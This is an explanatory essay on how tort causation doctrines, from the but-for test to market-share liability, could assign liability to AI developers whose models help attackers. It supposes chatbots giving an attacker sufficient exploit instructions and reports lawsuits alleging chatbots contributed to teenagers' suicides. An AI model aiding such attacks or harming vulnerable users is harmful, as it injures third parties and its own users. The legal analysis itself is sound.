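Someone who sues for negligence usually has to prove that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. Lawyers call this the but-for test. If a swimmer dies instantly of a heart attack while the lifeguard is asleep, the lifeguard's carelessness did not cause the death.

The but-for test gives a strange result when each of several causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose two careless campers start separate fires that merge and destroy a house. If either fire alone would have destroyed it, each camper can correctly argue that the house would have burned down anyway. Under a strict but-for test, the owner gets nothing, although the house would still be standing if both campers had been careful. Many courts make an exception and treat both fires as causes. Two interchangeable AI models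 that each have a marginal risk of zero present the same problem.

Williams and colleagues give an example with more participants, in which a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. No company could have prevented the disease alone, because at least four of the five would have had to protect the worker. Courts in some jurisdictions would nevertheless hold every company liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI developers could face similar claims if several models contribute to harming the same person, for example by producing sexual images of them without consent.

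The but-for test and consequential accounting both compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, but a court normally decides yes or no about one victim's harm. In the invented example, 20 attacks succeeded with the new model, and 14.8 would have succeeded without it. If the release never prevented an attack, 5.2 of the 20 successes, or 26%, depended on it. Without further evidence, no victim can show that the release more likely than not made the difference. All 20 victims could therefore lose in court, even though the release caused 5.2 of the attacks.

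Suppose there would have been only 8 successes without the release. Then 60% of the 20 successful attacks depended on it, and every victim could win, although 8 of them would have suffered an attack anyway. The company's liability jumps from nothing to all 20 attacks once the release more than doubles the number of successes. Courts in toxic-injury cases have sometimes looked for evidence of this doubling. The large laboratory trial of novices could not have provided that evidence because its main result was too imprecise.

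### Dust from two sources

A leading case on material contribution, *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), concerned a Scottish steelworker who got a lung disease from breathing silica dust. Much of the dust came from a pneumatic hammer, and the employer had no practical way to remove that dust. The rest came from grinding machines whose extraction equipment the employer had failed to maintain as the law required.

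The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court for such cases, held the employer liable. The worker had to prove only that the dust from the grinders had contributed materially to his disease, meaning more than trivially, even if it wasn't the main cause. Many lawyers see the decision as an exception to the but-for test, though they disagree about how far it extends.

Under the material contribution test, an employer can owe the full damages once its contribution is more than trivial, as the employer did in this case. The test is neither attributional nor consequential accounting, because a court doesn't have to calculate the grinders' share of the dust or how much healthier the worker would have been without it. For diseases that get worse with each exposure, English courts have since often divided the damages according to how much each employer contributed.

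California courts might not interpret the similar wording in SB 53 the same way. In negligence cases, they ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. California's standard jury instructions define this as more than a remote or trivial factor. The instructions usually include a but-for test, under which conduct doesn't qualify if the same harm would have occurred without it, but courts omit that test when several independent causes would each have been enough to produce the harm.

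### Paying by market share

Sometimes a victim can't find out whose product caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell sued makers of DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriage and that could cause cancer in the patients' daughters. About 200 companies had made it, and she couldn't identify the maker of the pills her mother had taken. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove it hadn't made those pills.

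Suppose three companies have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, and 100 women each suffer $1 million of harm. The companies owe $50 million, $30 million and $20 million, an attributional result that adds up to the full $100 million. If the smallest company had never made the drug, doctors would probably have prescribed a competitor's identical pills, and just as many women would have been harmed.

But the California rule is meant to make up for missing evidence, whereas attributional accounting divides a total even when every fact is known. In California, a company that can prove it didn't make the pills the victim's mother took owes that victim nothing. New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), where a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy had to pay even if it could show that the mother had taken a competitor's pill. New York's version is therefore closer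 to attributional accounting. The payments also don't always add up to the full damages, because each company in California owes only its own share, and a victim who can't sue the others recovers less.

Market-share liability doesn't suit most AI cases. Companies that run their own models can keep records showing which model an attacker used, though the developer of an open-weight model has no such records for private copies. AI models also differ in safety, while the DES pills were essentially the same. Suppose a well-protected model has 60% of all users and enables one attack per million users, while a poorly protected model has the other 40% and enables 20 per million. The well-protected model is involved in 7% of the attacks, but a rule based on users would assign it 60% of the damages.

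Britain has tried both proportional and full liability for mesothelioma. Medical evidence often can't show which employer's asbestos caused the disease, so in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) the House of Lords allowed victims to recover damages from employers who had materially increased the risk. In 2006 the Lords limited each employer's payment to its share of the risk. Within months, Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma and made each employer liable for the full amount. Under proportional liability, victims would have gone uncompensated for part of their loss if some employers were bankrupt and uninsured.

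### One attacker and two models

Suppose an attacker asks two chatbots, A and B, how to exploit the same software flaw. Each gives instructions that would have been enough on their own, and the attacker relies on both to cause $1 million of damage. Assume both developers were careless and the victim can meet every other requirement for a claim.

| Approach | Result for the developers | Total payment |
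|---|---|---|
| Strict but-for test | Neither is liable | $0 |
| Exception for several sufficient causes | Each can owe the full amount | $1 million |
| Material contribution | Each can owe the full amount if its model's role was more than trivial | $1 million |
| Equal shares | Each owes half | $1 million |

The total is still $1 million when each developer can owe the full amount, because the victim can't recover the same loss twice. A developer that pays everything can usually seek part of the money from the other. Holding each developer liable for the full amount partly resembles Weidema's view that several actors can each be fully responsible for the same harm.

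The result changes if the attacker uses only A, while B was merely available. B's developer has then contributed nothing to the attack. A consequential analysis still gives A an effect of zero if the attacker would otherwise have used B with the same success. Courts tend to be less receptive to this argument. A thief can't usually avoid paying for a stolen car by proving that another thief was about to take it. So the but-for test and consequential accounting give different results when the alternative is another person's wrongdoing that never took place.

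If the attacker could have found the instructions in a public manual, A's developer would have a better argument, but not an automatic defence. The manual would be evidence about whether the attacker needed the model and whether the model's answer was unreasonable. SB 53's exclusion for public information would not decide the case, because it applies only to the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

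### The user's own act

Developers can also argue that the user's decision to cause harm broke the chain of causation. This defence is usually weaker if the user's act was foreseeable, particularly if the reason for taking precautions was to prevent such acts. AI companies' safety frameworks describe in detail how criminals might misuse their models, which makes it hard to call such misuse unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues think the case for liability may be especially strong if a company recognises a risk, adds safeguards and then weakens them because a competitor has none.

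OpenAI has used a version of the argument in court. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company in California, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that Raine's misuse of the chatbot had caused or contributed to the harm.

An earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, also followed a teenager's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. The ruling dealt largely with whether the chatbot app was a product and whether its output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could determine what had caused the death.

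These cases are an imperfect guide to lawsuits over attacks on other people. In a suicide case, the victim was the company's own user, and the company may have seen signs of distress in the conversations. The victim of a cyberattack may have had no contact with the company, and would first have to persuade a court that the company owed strangers a duty to prevent its users' crimes.
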